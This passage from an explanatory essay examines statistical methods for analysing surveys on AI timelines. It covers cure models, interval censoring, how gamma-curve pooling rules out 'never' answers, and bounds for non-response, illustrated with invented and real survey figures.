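In the invented poll, people ticked a period and had no way to express doubt. Each person's curve therefore jumps from 0% to 100% somewhere in the period they chose, and averaging the curves is the same as counting people. Leaving aside the 30 who said the question cannot be answered, the pooled curve reaches 31% after 10 years, 51% after 25 and 64% after 50. It ends at 76% if everyone who chose "more than 50 years" expects the milestone to happen. Treating answers as sudden jumps makes people look more certain than they probably are, but a list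 of periods doesn't give the analyst enough information to do better.

Absurdly late dates distort the pooled curve only slightly, because one person can't move the average of 100 people's probabilities for any year by more than one percentage point.

### Separating whether from when

Cancer researchers have long needed curves like these. In 1949 J. W. Boag wanted to estimate how many patients a treatment had cured, but some of those still alive at the end of a study would later die of the disease, and nobody could yet tell which. He treated the patients as a mixture of two groups, one that was cured and one whose survival times followed a particular curve. Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage published a similar model in 1952, in which cured patients die at the same rate as the general population.

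Applied to a timeline survey, the model has two parts:

F(t) = p · G(t)

F(t) is the probability that the milestone happens by year *t*, and *p* is the probability that it ever happens. G(t), the conditional timeline, is the probability that the milestone happens by year *t* if it ever happens, so G(t) always rises to 100%.

Ben's answers show why the two parts need separate names. His *p* is 60%. He gives the milestone a 30% chance by 2060, which is half of 60%, so his conditional median is 2060. But his overall probability doesn't reach 50% until 2100. When asked for his median, he could truthfully give either year, depending on whether he is supposed to assume that the milestone happens.

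To get the overall median from a conditional timeline, we find the year when G(t) equals 0.5/*p*. The same rule applies to a poll with "never" answers, except that *p* replaces the share of people who gave a date.

In 1982 Vernon Farewell extended the model so that a patient's characteristics could affect the chance of a cure and the survival time separately. A survey researcher could use this to re-examine the Swedish finding that people who say they know more about AI give later dates for superintelligence. The model would separately estimate how self-reported knowledge is related to expecting superintelligence at all and to the date given.

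When pooling several people's answers, the analyst should multiply each person's two probabilities before averaging. Suppose Dan gives the milestone a 90% chance of ever happening and, if it does, an 80% chance of happening by 2050. Eva's figures are 30% and 20%. Dan's overall probability for 2050 is then 72% and Eva's is 6%, so the average is 39%. If we average the parts first, we get 60% and 50%, which multiply to only 30%. This is too low because it gives Eva's late dates as much weight as Dan's early ones, even though she thinks the milestone will probably never happen.

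The survey by Dreksler and colleagues on AI systems with subjective experience provides the data required for the model, because it included both fixed-year questions and a separate question about "never". The researchers report averages as well as medians, and the average of people's probabilities for each year gives the pooled curve.

| | In 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
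| AI researchers | 12% | 34% | 61% | 71% |
| US public | 16% | 36% | 58% | 63% |

The last column is 100% minus the average probability of "never", which was 29% for researchers and 37% for the public. If we draw straight lines between the points, the researchers' curve reaches 50% in about 2073 and the public's in about 2077. If we assume that such a system will eventually exist, the medians move to about 2038 for researchers and 2032 for the public.

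These years are rough estimates, because there is no information between 2034 and 2100, and some people's answers to the two questions may not be consistent. But the assumption makes a difference of roughly 35 to 45 years, which is too large for the straight lines to explain. Neither group's average ever reaches 75%, whatever the shape of the curves.

### Answers that cover different periods

If everyone chooses from the same list, combining the answers only requires counting them. It is harder when the periods overlap, as when one person answers "before 2050" and another "between 2040 and 2080". Statisticians call these answers *interval-censored* because each gives only the limits between which the date falls. Bruce Turnbull published the standard way of combining them in 1976.

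Suppose a pollster randomly assigns 50 people a list of answers with cut-offs at 10 and 25 years, and another 50 a list with a cut-off only at 25 years.

| | Within 10 years | 11 to 25 years | More than 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Second list | 35 for both periods together | | 15 |

We want to know how many of all 100 people expect the milestone within 10 years, but 35 of them said only "within 25 years". Turnbull's method finds the answer by repetition:

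1. Start with a guess, such as an equal share for each period.
2. Divide the 35 people between the first two periods in proportion to the guess, which puts 17.5 in each.
3. Add the people whose period is known. The totals are now 37.5, 27.5 and 35.
4. Use these totals as the new guess and divide the 35 people again. This time 20.2 go into the first period and 14.8 into the second.
5. Repeat until the totals stop changing.

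They settle at 43.3, 21.7 and 35. The vague answers end up divided two to one, like the answers from the first list. We could have seen that at once in such a small example, but not with dozens of overlapping periods. The result is the distribution that makes the observed answers most probable. "Never" can be included as one more period, later than all the others.

The method assumes that people given one list would have answered much like people given the other. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, but Schwarz's television experiment showed that a list can change people's answers. The assumption is much harder to defend if an analyst merges Michie's 1972 poll with the Dartmouth poll of 2006, because those polls reached different people 34 years apart.

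Turnbull's method also gives only the total for each period, so an analyst who wants a median year still has to interpolate.

### Late or never?

The lack of detail within a period matters most for the last period, which has no end. Suppose a poll without a "never" option finds that 40% of people expect the milestone within 25 years, another 20% expect it in 26 to 50 years, and 40% choose "more than 50 years". All we know about the longer term is that *p* · G(50) is 60%. The share who expect the milestone at all could be anywhere from 60%, if all of them expect it within 50 years, to 100%, if only 60% of them do. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range.

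A curve fitted to the first 50 years also gives values for later years, but this doesn't solve the problem because more than one curve can fit the same answers. The following two curves both fit the poll perfectly.

| Years from now | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 75% | 77% |
| 200 | 80% | 88% |
| Eventually | 80% | 100% |

On curve A, the gap between the curve and 80% halves every 25 years. On curve B, the odds that the milestone has happened are multiplied by 2.25 each time the number of years doubles. From the same data, an analyst who chose curve A would report that a fifth of the people meant "never", while one who chose curve B would report that nobody did.

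Medical researchers also have to distinguish patients who will die of a disease later from those who never will, and Farewell asked in the title of a 1986 paper whether the mixture models used for this are worth the risk. But if researchers follow patients for 20 years and hardly anyone dies of the disease after the eighth year, they have good evidence that the rest are cured. Pollsters can't wait that long, so they need a follow-up question that separates "later" from "never".

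### How the researcher surveys removed "never"

The best-known surveys of AI researchers average people's curves at each year, but those curves can't level off below 100%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first of these surveys, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. Respondents gave three points on a curve for each milestone, either by estimating its probability by three given years or by naming the years by which it would reach three given probabilities.

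To turn three points into a full curve, Grace and her colleagues used the *gamma distribution*, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the curve's shape and one for how far it stretches over time. For each respondent, they chose the gamma curve with the smallest total of squared distances from the three points. They then averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance that within 122 years all occupations could be automated.

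Every gamma curve starts at 0% and approaches 100% over time. In the two-part model, this is equivalent to setting *p* to 100% for everyone.

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance of full automation within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50, and a 50% chance that it will never happen. The survey asks only for the first three numbers. One gamma curve fits them to within about a percentage point. It reaches 50% after 66 years and 90% after about 218, although the respondent thinks the chance will never go above 50%.

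In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about a slightly easier milestone, machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they acknowledge that the gamma curve assumes the probabilities will eventually reach 100%, although respondents may see some chance that the milestone will never be achieved. They think this assumption is probably part of the reason their pooled curve was so steep, and advise readers to remember it when looking at dates far in the future.

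They also pooled the curves by taking the median of everyone's shape numbers and the median of everyone's stretch numbers, then drawing one gamma curve from the two, rather than averaging probabilities. They cite evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts, and it is less sensitive to outliers. The drawback here is that the pooled curve is also a gamma curve, so it has to reach 100% whatever people believe.

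The year for a 50% chance was about 2060 with either method. That is reassuring for readers who only want that year, but it doesn't show that the treatment of "never" is harmless, because both methods started from gamma curves.

### Reanalysing the 2023 survey

Adamczewski tested how much such choices matter by reanalysing the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, who had also averaged gamma curves.

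A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski first replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, and also tried other standard families. The pooled results barely changed.

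This suggests that the gamma curve's poor fit to individual answers has little effect on the total. But the alternatives were also distributions that eventually reach 100%, so Adamczewski's comparison doesn't show what would happen if the curves could level off below 100%.

The pooling method made a big difference. The table shows the year in which the pooled curve reaches each level.

| Milestone and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
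|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues' own 50% year for all occupations is 2116, slightly later than the one in Adamczewski's table.)

The average probability of full automation reaches 80% in 2843, but this date reflects disagreement among respondents rather than a forecast for the distant future. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that individual curves gave for full automation by 2100 and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. For 2500, most of the curves were close to 100%, but a sizeable minority were still far below it and held the average down. The average eventually reaches 80% only because the curves fitted to these sceptics' answers must eventually rise. If those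 curves could level off, the average might well never reach 80%.

Median pooling takes the median of people's probabilities at each year instead of the average. Adamczewski chose it mainly because it conveniently gives the same result whether you take the median probability at each year or the median year at each probability, which isn't true of averages. He had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

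Median pooling works badly for surveys with many "never" answers because it can hide the minority view. In the invented poll, again leaving aside the 30 people who said that the question cannot be answered, the median of the other 70 curves is 0% until about year 24 and 100% after that. The 17 people who said "never" have no visible effect on where it ends. In the Swedish survey, 71.6% said that AI will not come to do all jobs, so the median curve stays at 0% forever and does not reflect the Swedes who do expect it. The average curve would end at about 76% in the invented poll and 28% in the Swedish survey, which describes both groups much better.

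For a forecast, the median is easier to defend than the average. The average of many people's probabilities tends to be too close to 50%, and a few people with extreme views can move it noticeably at the early and late ends of the curve. A forecaster who uses the median should still report the average probability that the milestone will ever be reached as well.

A single pooled curve doesn't show how much people disagree, so analysts should also report the spread of answers, whichever method they use. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of the researchers' probabilities ran from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for full automation by 2103.

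### How the form of the question changes the curve

In the 2023 survey, questions that fixed the year produced later forecasts than questions that fixed the probability. Some researchers were asked how long it would take for the chance of machines doing every task to reach 50%, and their median answer was 20 years. Others were asked for the probability 20 years from now, and their median answer was 30%. That median didn't reach 50% until the question asked about 40 years.

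Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019. Their estimate of the effect of fixed-probability questions is −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which makes timelines about 57% as long, or 43% shorter. They seem to misread this result when they write that the timelines were 57% shorter.

Some of the difference could come from people who doubt that the milestone will ever happen, since only the fixed-year questions let them express this. But this can't explain all of it, because the difference also appeared for a milestone that few researchers consider impossible, automating a retail salesperson's job. Researchers who were asked for the probability by 2043 gave a median of 50%, yet about 85% of those who had to name a year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

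Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and her colleagues average the two. The average is a reasonable compromise, but it mixes answers that allow for "never" with answers that don't.

A newer round of the survey has the same large gap between tasks and occupations. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts collected answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The 50% year was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, both earlier than in the 2023 survey. The researchers who ran the survey say it isn't clear why the gap is so large.

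The later year depends more on how the analyst treats "never". If some of the people whose fitted curves are still low in 2098 believe full automation is impossible, the true pooled curve would be lower than the published one and would reach 50% later, or not at all.

### Why one answer of 0% can ruin a pooled forecast

Some forecasters prefer to pool probabilities with the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To pool *n* people's answers, you multiply their odds together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back to a probability.

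The geometric mean of odds is attractive because it gives more weight than a simple average to very low and very high probabilities. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who say 1% and 10%. Their average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. This larger drop makes sense if the first person has good reasons for being ten times as doubtful.

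But a probability of 0% means odds of zero, and anything multiplied by zero is zero. If 999 people give the milestone a 90% chance by 2100 and one person says 0%, the pooled probability is 0%. An answer of 100% makes the odds infinite, so the pooled probability becomes 100%. If the survey has both answers, the pooled probability is undefined.

Answers of 0% and "never" are both common. In the 2023 survey, at least half of the researchers asked for the probability of full automation within 10 years said 0%. A person who says "never" gives 0% for every year, so even one such answer would keep the pooled curve at zero forever.

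An analyst can replace each 0% with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. Suppose 80 people say 50% and 20 people say 0%.

| Replacement for 0% | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 14% |

Nobody answered 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, and we can't tell from the data which is the best substitute for "never", so Adamczewski doesn't recommend the method for headline results. The ordinary average gives 40% and needs no substitute, because it can count "never" as 0%. Its drawback is that it is less responsive to small probabilities.

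### Asking whether before asking when

The simplest way to get both parts of the model is to ask for them separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that did this. The institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records).

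The milestone was agreement among more than half of the panelists that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a human doing the same work. Panelists gave the probability that this agreement comes before 2100 and, if it does, the year they expect it.

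The median expert gave an 80% probability. In the conditional timeline, the chance was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and the conditional median year for superforecasters was 2047.

We can get an approximate overall timeline for the experts by multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8.

| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
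| If it happens before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Overall | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional values for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057 or 2058. One of the institute's headings gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast without mentioning the condition. A reader could easily take this to mean a 50% chance by 2050, but the experts' two answers together imply about 40%.

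The remaining 20% covers both never and every date after 2099. The institute could separate them by asking panelists who give less than 100% how likely the milestone is to happen after 2099. The wording also makes this a forecast of what panelists will say. AGI might exist for years before most of them agree that it does, or they might agree too early. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, a commenter thanked the Forecasting Research Institute for rewording an earlier result after critics pointed out a similar problem.

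Another reason to treat 2057 as approximate is that the 80% is the median of the experts' probabilities and 2050 is the median of their dates, and these may be different experts' answers. Suppose a panel has three members. Their probabilities that the milestone will ever happen are 100%, 80% and 20%, and their probabilities that it will happen by 2050, if it ever does, are 90%, 50% and 10%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the members' own products depends on who gave which answers.

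| | Most confident member | Middle member | Least confident member | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident people expect it early | 100% × 90% = 90% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 20% × 10% = 2% | 44% | 40% |
| Confident people expect it late | 100% × 10% = 10% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 20% × 90% = 18% | 23% | 18% |

The first pattern seems more likely for AI, because people who expect a milestone soon usually have little doubt that it will happen. If so, multiplying the medians gives a fairly good estimate. But the institute doesn't have to rely on that estimate. Its panelists answered both questions, so it could multiply each panelist's two answers, average the results at each year, and publish the overall curve beside the conditional one.

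## What should be done with people who give no answer?

The medians and pooled curves for the invented poll mostly left out the 30 people who said the question cannot be answered. Analysts of real surveys usually do the same. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave Swiss survey, excluded "I don't know" answers from all its numerical analyses. Krell notes in *Silent Identities* that survey analysts often remove such answers and that this can bias the results.

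Leaving out the people who give no answer has the same effect on the result as assuming that their answers would have split the same way as everyone else's. Of the 70 people in the invented poll who did answer, 36 (51%) expect AI to do every job within 25 years. A newspaper that reports that 51% of the public expects this in effect assumes that about 15 of the other 30 people do too.

### Who says "don't know"?

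That assumption is less safe because the people who give no answer are not a random selection of the public. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Older people, women and people with less education were more likely to rate none of the six. Most people who gave no rating said they could not assess the question. The share giving that answer ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

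Missing answers can add up across questions. For each of the six uses, between 756 and 788 of the 1,000 respondents in Britain gave a rating, but only 666 rated all six. An analyst who kept only those 666 would lose a third of the sample.

The pattern is similar outside AI. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) analyses how 83,368 people answered factual questions about science. "Don't know" was more common among older people and less common among people informed about science. Women chose it slightly more often than men.

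Women may answer "don't know" more often than men mainly because they guess less, rather than because they know less. The Argument's *What women "don't know"*, an article about the US magazine's own polls, reports that women chose "I don't know" more often on 90 of 98 questions, including on AI's impact on society. The average gap was under five percentage points. The article cites research by Mary-Kate Lizotte and Andrew Sidman, who found that women said "don't know" about 1.5 times as often as men in tests of political knowledge. When they corrected for lucky guesses, the gap between men's and women's scores shrank by about 36%. So if a man and a woman are equally unsure about AI, he may answer "11 to 25 years" while she answers "don't know".

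The people who do answer may also be unsure. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) covers 161 questions from 11 surveys and finds that the percentage who said "don't know" explains about half the variation in how confident the others were. If 30% of people can't answer a timeline question, many of the other 70% are probably unsure of the dates they gave.

### Which way would they move the median?

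If some groups answer less often than others, this biases the median only if those groups would also give different dates. Fors Connolly and colleagues found no significant relationship between sex and dates in their Swedish survey, so having fewer answers from women might not matter much. Knowledge is more likely to matter, but the evidence on it is mixed.

People with less technical knowledge seem to give earlier dates. In the GovAI survey, Americans without a degree in computer science or engineering put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10 years at 55% on average, compared with 48% for those with one. The true gap may be larger, because Zhang and Dafoe gave everyone who didn't answer the same average value, which narrows it. They also cite a study by Toby Walsh in which the median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among readers of a news article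 about AI. If the people who say "don't know" resemble these readers, leaving them out makes the median too late.

On the other hand, people with less knowledge may be more likely to say "never". Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted their respondents into three groups by what they expected from AI. The smallest group, about 11%, expected almost nothing, and only a third of them foresaw even major medical advances. Compared with others, people who rated their knowledge of AI highly had 2.78 times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than this one. The researchers didn't use the question about all jobs to form the groups, but people who expect so little from AI seem unlikely to expect it to do every job, so leaving them out would make the median too early.

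The two effects could cancel out. If 15 of the 30 people who gave no answer in the invented poll would have said "within 10 years" and the other 15 "never", the median for all 100 is about 24 years, the same as for the 70 who answered. The median falls to about 19 years if 20 would have said "within 10 years" and 10 "never", and rises to about 36 if those numbers are reversed.

### Worst-case bounds

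The economist Charles Manski proposed starting with what the data show without any assumption about the missing answers. Suppose that a share *d* of the sample gives no answer, and a share *p* of the others expects the milestone by year *t*. Those who are known to expect it make up (1 − *d*)*p* of the whole sample. If none of the people without an answer agree with them, that is the total. If all of them do, the total is higher by *d*. So the share of everyone who expects the milestone by year *t* lies between

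(1 − *d*)*p* and (1 − *d*)*p* + *d*.

In the invented poll, *d* is 30%. For 25 years, *p* is 36/70, so the bounds are 36% and 66%.

| Answer | Share of the 70 who answered | Lowest share of all 100 | Highest share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 31% | 22% | 52% |
| Within 25 years | 51% | 36% | 66% |
| Within 50 years | 64% | 45% | 75% |
| Never | 24% | 17% | 47% |

The bounds are always 30 percentage points apart because 30% of people gave no answer. Asking 10,000 people instead of 100 wouldn't narrow that gap if 30% still gave no answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of these methods, stresses this difference between missing answers and sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

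The median has bounds too. It is earliest if everyone without an answer expects the milestone immediately and latest if they all say "never". In terms of the people who answered, counted from the earliest date, it therefore lies between the points

(0.5 − *d*)/(1 − *d*) and 0.5/(1 − *d*)

of the way through. With *d* at 30%, these points are 29% and 71%, or the 20th and the 50th of the 70 people. The 20th said "within 10 years", and interpolation puts that person at about nine years. The 50th is one of the eight who said "more than 50 years". The median could be anywhere from under 10 years to over 50. If half or more of a sample gives no answer, there are no limits on the median at all.

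### What the bounds show in real surveys

These wide intervals become much more useful when fewer people decline to answer. In the GovAI survey, 13% of respondents gave no forecast for the next 10 years. The median would be in the 40–60% range if they had all chosen the lowest range of probabilities, and in the 60–80% range if they had all chosen the highest. The published median of 54% falls within these limits, although it came from a filled-in value.

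The bounds can also show which claims could change if we had the missing answers. Between 39% and 52% of GovAI's respondents gave high-level machine intelligence more than a 60% chance within 10 years, so we can't tell whether they were a majority. The bounds for the share who gave it more than a 60% chance within 50 years are 68% and 83%, which is a clear majority whatever the people who gave no answer thought.

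The Swedish result on AI that does all jobs is even more secure. The 71.6% who said that it will not happen are about 672 of the 938 people in the table, which leaves out 88 of the 1,026 respondents. The "never" share of all respondents would be about 65% (672/1,026) if none of the 88 agreed and about 74% (760/1,026) if all of them did, so the median respondent says "never" in either case. The upper limit may be too high, because some of the 88 could have said that AI will do all jobs and then skipped the question about when.

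The method works much less well for people who never took part. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited 4,046 people, and about three-quarters didn't complete the survey. If we count them all as missing answers, the "never" share could be anywhere from 17% to 93%.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) gives an even more extreme example. A New York Times/Siena College poll in the summer of 2024 reached only about 1.4% of the voters it tried to contact. The usual calculation, which also drops people who said they didn't know, gives Donald Trump 54.4% of the vote with a margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the result is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

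Results like this explain why the bounds took so long to catch on. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very conservative. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) dates the formal theory to a 1989 paper by Manski.

Cochran's objection is fair, since few people believe that all non-respondents think alike. But non-respondents can differ from respondents. Grace and colleagues looked up 399 AI researchers who had ignored their 2016 survey. These researchers had spent an average of 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for those who responded, and had far more citations. Grace and colleagues couldn't look up their beliefs, so they couldn't tell whether the more senior people would have given later dates.

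### Assuming a little about the missing answers

Dominitz and Manski suggest setting limits on what non-respondents could think, instead of assuming nothing about them or assuming they are like the people who answered. If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents preferred Trump, the margin of error in the New York Times poll falls from 49.3 points to 19.7. That is still wide, but readers can see which assumption produced it and decide whether they believe that assumption.

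Suppose that between 20% and 60% of the 30 people in the invented poll expect the milestone within 25 years. That adds between 6 and 18 people to the 36, so the bounds become 42% and 54%. But the 20% and 60% are hard to justify. An election pollster knows roughly how many voters belong to each party, but nobody has comparable information about people who won't give a date for AI.

A newspaper that wants a single figure could use the midpoint of the bounds, which adds half of the missing people to the count. For the next 10 years this gives 37%, which can't be wrong by more than 15 points. Leaving out the 30 people who gave no answer gives 31%, which could be 21 points too low.

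Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint for elections with two candidates when the pollster knows nothing about the non-respondents. The midpoint makes less sense for a curve that covers many dates. If none of the 70 people who answered expect AI to do every job by next week, the bounds for next week are 0% and 30%, and the midpoint is 15%. That would mean 15 of the 30 people who gave no answer expect AI to do every job by next week, which is hard to believe.

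### Borrowing answers from similar people

Weighting and imputation both use the answers of similar people. *Weighting* gives extra weight to respondents from groups that answered less often. *Imputation* fills in each missing answer with a value based on other people's answers. If we know who in the invented poll follows news about AI, we can use that to decide which people are similar.

| | Gave no answer | Answered | Expect it within 25 years |
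|---|---|---|---|
| Follow AI news (40 people) | 6 | 34 | 24 |
| Don't follow it (60 people) | 24 | 36 | 12 |

Among those who answered, 71% of the people who follow the news expect the milestone within 25 years, compared with 33% of the others. If we apply these rates to the people who didn't answer, about four of the six who follow the news and eight of the 24 who don't would expect it. That puts the overall share at 48%, slightly lower than the 51% we get by leaving out everyone who didn't answer.

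This is an improvement if people who follow the news equally closely have similar views whether or not they answer. But two people of the same age, education and interest in AI may differ because one of them thinks the date is unknowable. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), a study of poverty in Australia, discusses a stronger version of this assumption, that answers are missing completely at random. It calls this implausible for people who decline voluntary surveys, although survey designers usually build it into their weights. Dominitz and Manski go further and call weighting and imputation "useless" when nothing is known about the people who didn't respond. Without the assumption of similar views, the bounds in the invented poll are still 36% and 66%, however much we know about who reads the news.

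Imputation can also hide how many answers were missing, as it did in Zhang and Dafoe's table of forecasts. They were more careful in their statistical models, where they added a variable marking the people who hadn't answered a question if more than 10% of its answers were missing, as GovAI explains in its appendix on methods. A note under the table with the number of filled-in answers would have shown readers how many were missing.

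### Asking again

A follow-up question replaces some of the analyst's assumptions with data. The Argument sometimes asks undecided people to choose again from a list without "I don't know". Because it keeps the first answer, readers can see how many people were unsure and which way they leaned.

A timeline survey could follow up with "Do you think it is more likely or less likely than not to happen by 2050?" Suppose that eight of the 30 people say "more likely", 10 say "less likely" and 12 still decline. If we treat 2050 as 25 years away, 44 people now expect the milestone by then, and the 12 could raise that to 56, so the bounds narrow from 36–66% to 44–56%. People can instead give a range, such as 2040 to 2090, which Turnbull's method can combine with the other answers.

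This assumes that the second answer expresses a view the person already had, and evidence from tests of political knowledge gives little support for that. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* reports little sign that people who answer "don't know" have partial knowledge. In a comment on The Argument's article, a co-author of another study of these answers wrote that they usually reflect a true lack of knowledge in both men and women, though some women did know more than they claimed. The commenter thought that prompting people may be wise, but that removing the "don't know" option would be "a great mistake".

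Those studies asked about facts, and a person can have a vague expectation about AI without knowing any facts about it. Still, a pollster should publish the original and prompted answers separately, because the narrower bounds are unjustified if the 18 people who answered when prompted were choosing at random.

It may be better to ask why people declined. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows how this helps in a study of HIV in Malawi. Some test results were missing because data collection was careless or people had moved away, and the researchers assumed these reasons were unrelated to whether someone had HIV. Treating these people like the rest of the sample and keeping worst-case bounds only for the others with missing results gave a narrower interval.

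In the invented poll, suppose 10 of the 30 people say they didn't want to spend time on the question. If we assume they would have answered like the 70 who answered, about five of them expect the milestone within 25 years. That leaves 20 people unaccounted for, and the bounds become 41% and 61%. This assumption could be wrong here too, because people who don't want to think about AI may have different expectations from those who do.

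### Giving each person a very wide range

A forecaster who wants one curve for all 100 people can assign a very wide distribution of dates to everyone who declined to answer. This treats them as uncertain instead of assuming they are as confident as the people who answered, and it makes the pooled curve flatter. But the forecaster has to invent that distribution, and there is more than one way to represent having no idea.

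Suppose the forecaster assumes that each of the 30 people expects the milestone between one and 1,000 years from now. The pooled result depends heavily on how the forecaster spreads the probability over that range. One way is to make every year equally likely. Another is to give a third of the probability to years 1 to 10, a third to years 10 to 100 and a third to years 100 to 1,000, with early years more likely than later ones within each period (an even spread on a logarithmic scale).

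| Distribution given to the 30 people | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally likely | 22% | 37% | 47% | More than 50 years |
| Even on a logarithmic scale | 32% | 50% | 62% | About 25 years |

Both distributions cover the same thousand years, and neither is obviously a better description of ignorance. Neither allows for "never", though a third could. A forecaster who uses this method should therefore try several distributions and publish the results next to the curve for the people who answered.

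Dominitz and Manski mention a related Bayesian approach, in which the analyst chooses a distribution for the unknown share of non-respondents who hold a view. The analyst might say, for example, that probably between 10 and 20 of the 30 non-respondents expect the milestone within 25 years. This is also a judgement, but it gives a range for the final percentage, which shows readers how uncertain it is.

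### When there is no date to fill in

All of these methods assume that the missing answer exists. This assumption is reasonable for an HIV test, because a person who moved away before being tested either has the virus or doesn't. It is usually reasonable for an election poll too, since many people who hang up have a candidate in mind.

Imputing a date isn't reasonable for someone who thinks that "every job as well as people can" doesn't describe a definite event. That person has no unstated date, so an imputed "2050" can't be a good or bad estimate of what they think. The same is true of someone who understands the question but has concluded that no date is more believable than another. The poll measures what people expect, and these people have no expectation, even though AI will either do every job by 2050 or it won't.

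Researchers who study attitudes to AI face a similar problem with people who haven't heard of it. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses a question from the World Values Survey, an international study, that offers "not heard of AI" as an answer. The main analysis compares only people with a favourable or unfavourable view. A separate analysis compares everyone who expressed a view with those who hadn't heard of AI. Both analyses leave out people who answered "don't know", because they may well have heard of AI.

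A timeline survey can likewise count people who reject the question as a separate group. Suppose that 12 of the 30 people say the milestone is meaningless and the other 18 don't know. The pollster can report that between 36% and 54% of people expect AI to do every job within 25 years, and that 12% reject the question. Only the 18 who don't know widen the range. The 12 stay in the total of 100, so the report doesn't overstate the share of people who expect the milestone, and the pollster doesn't have to make up dates for them.
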